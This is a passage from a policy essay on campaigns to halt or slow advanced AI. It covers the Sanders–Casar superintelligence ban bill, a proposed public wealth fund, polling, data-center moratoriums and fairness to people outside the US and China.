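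Opponents inside the industry also talk mostly about safety. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". A public wealth fund would give him no reason to drop his support for a ban.

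These groups can work with people whose main concern is capture as long as they all want a halt, but they may split when someone offers a deal. If AI companies gave the public half their stock, people who wanted a fairer division might vote to lift a moratorium, while those who feared extinction would vote to keep it. Companies therefore have a reason to offer money before a slowdown, and campaigners who want both should put them in the same bill, as Sanders did in March.

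The polls are consistent with support for sharing AI's benefits as well as for stopping its development. About half the workers in Groundwork Collaborative's survey expected owners and executives to gain most, but people could give that answer whether they wanted to tax the owners or shut down their companies. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, which fits conditional opposition better than a permanent ban. Groundwork campaigns on economic issues, so its findings would be more convincing if a neutral pollster replicated them. A pollster could also ask people whether they would accept faster AI development in return for, say, $1,000 a year or a public seat on each company's board.

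Campaigners have more influence than they did a year ago. By March, more than 100 American communities had passed moratoriums on data centers, and 12 states were considering their own. MacCarthy and Klaus call the backlash crucial to the Democrats' victories in the November elections. But Cappelletti reported in September that the superintelligence ban was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress and that Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Even if the new Congress is friendlier, he could veto any bill it passes.

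### People with no vote where AI is built

The United States and China lead in building advanced AI, and more than three-quarters of the world's people live elsewhere. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds a superintelligence, she will bear her share of the risk. They conclude that, in fairness, she should get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They add that rules on compensation shouldn't be so strict that they prevent worthwhile risks, such as those of developing new medicines.

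American proposals to share the gains mostly leave out people outside the United States. The moratorium bill would require AI companies to share their wealth "with the people of the United States", and Sanders's fund would pay Americans. If the fund paid out $350 billion a year and split it equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $44. If it instead gave a tenth of the money to the world's poorest 700 million people, they would get $50 each, and each American would get about $100 less. An American who opposes AI on behalf of the powerless, but would drop her opposition in return for a payment to Americans alone, is bargaining for a fairly privileged group.

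The export ban in the moratorium bill would affect other countries more directly. A poor country that wanted a large AI data center would have to pass laws like America's before it could buy American hardware. This might protect its workers, but its citizens would have no say in writing the American laws.

Some governments could demand better terms. The most advanced chips depend on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. Large markets such as India and the European Union could make access conditional on a share of the benefits. Malawi has little that AI companies need, so it would probably have to bargain as part of a larger group.

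International agreements have offered such countries little. More than 60 civil society organizations and experts have called for a worldwide halt to frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Governments have agreed to much less. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), in The Next Web, reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Testing and warnings could make people everywhere a little safer but wouldn't give the girl in Azerbaijan any income from AI or control over it.

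Voters and companies in the countries that build AI will affect her whatever they choose, though she can't vote there. If Americans halt AI, she may wait longer for a medicine she needs, and if they carry on, she may die in an accident she had no chance to prevent. Someone might argue that neither those voters nor those companies may decide for her. But giving everyone in the world a veto wouldn't solve this, because whatever was proposed, including a halt, somebody would veto it.

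Opponents can still make their decision fairer to her. They can use elections, protests and boycotts instead of violence, consider how a halt would harm people abroad, and include foreigners in the terms they demand. They can also prefer measures that others could later reverse. If a three-year halt turned out to be a mistake, governments could end it early, although that would not restore the time or lives already lost. A company's decision to launch a superintelligence might be impossible to reverse. A permanent ban would be harder to reverse than a temporary halt, but a later legislature could still repeal it. The case for acting without the consent of people abroad is therefore strongest for a temporary halt, provided its supporters use the time to give those people a say in what happens next.
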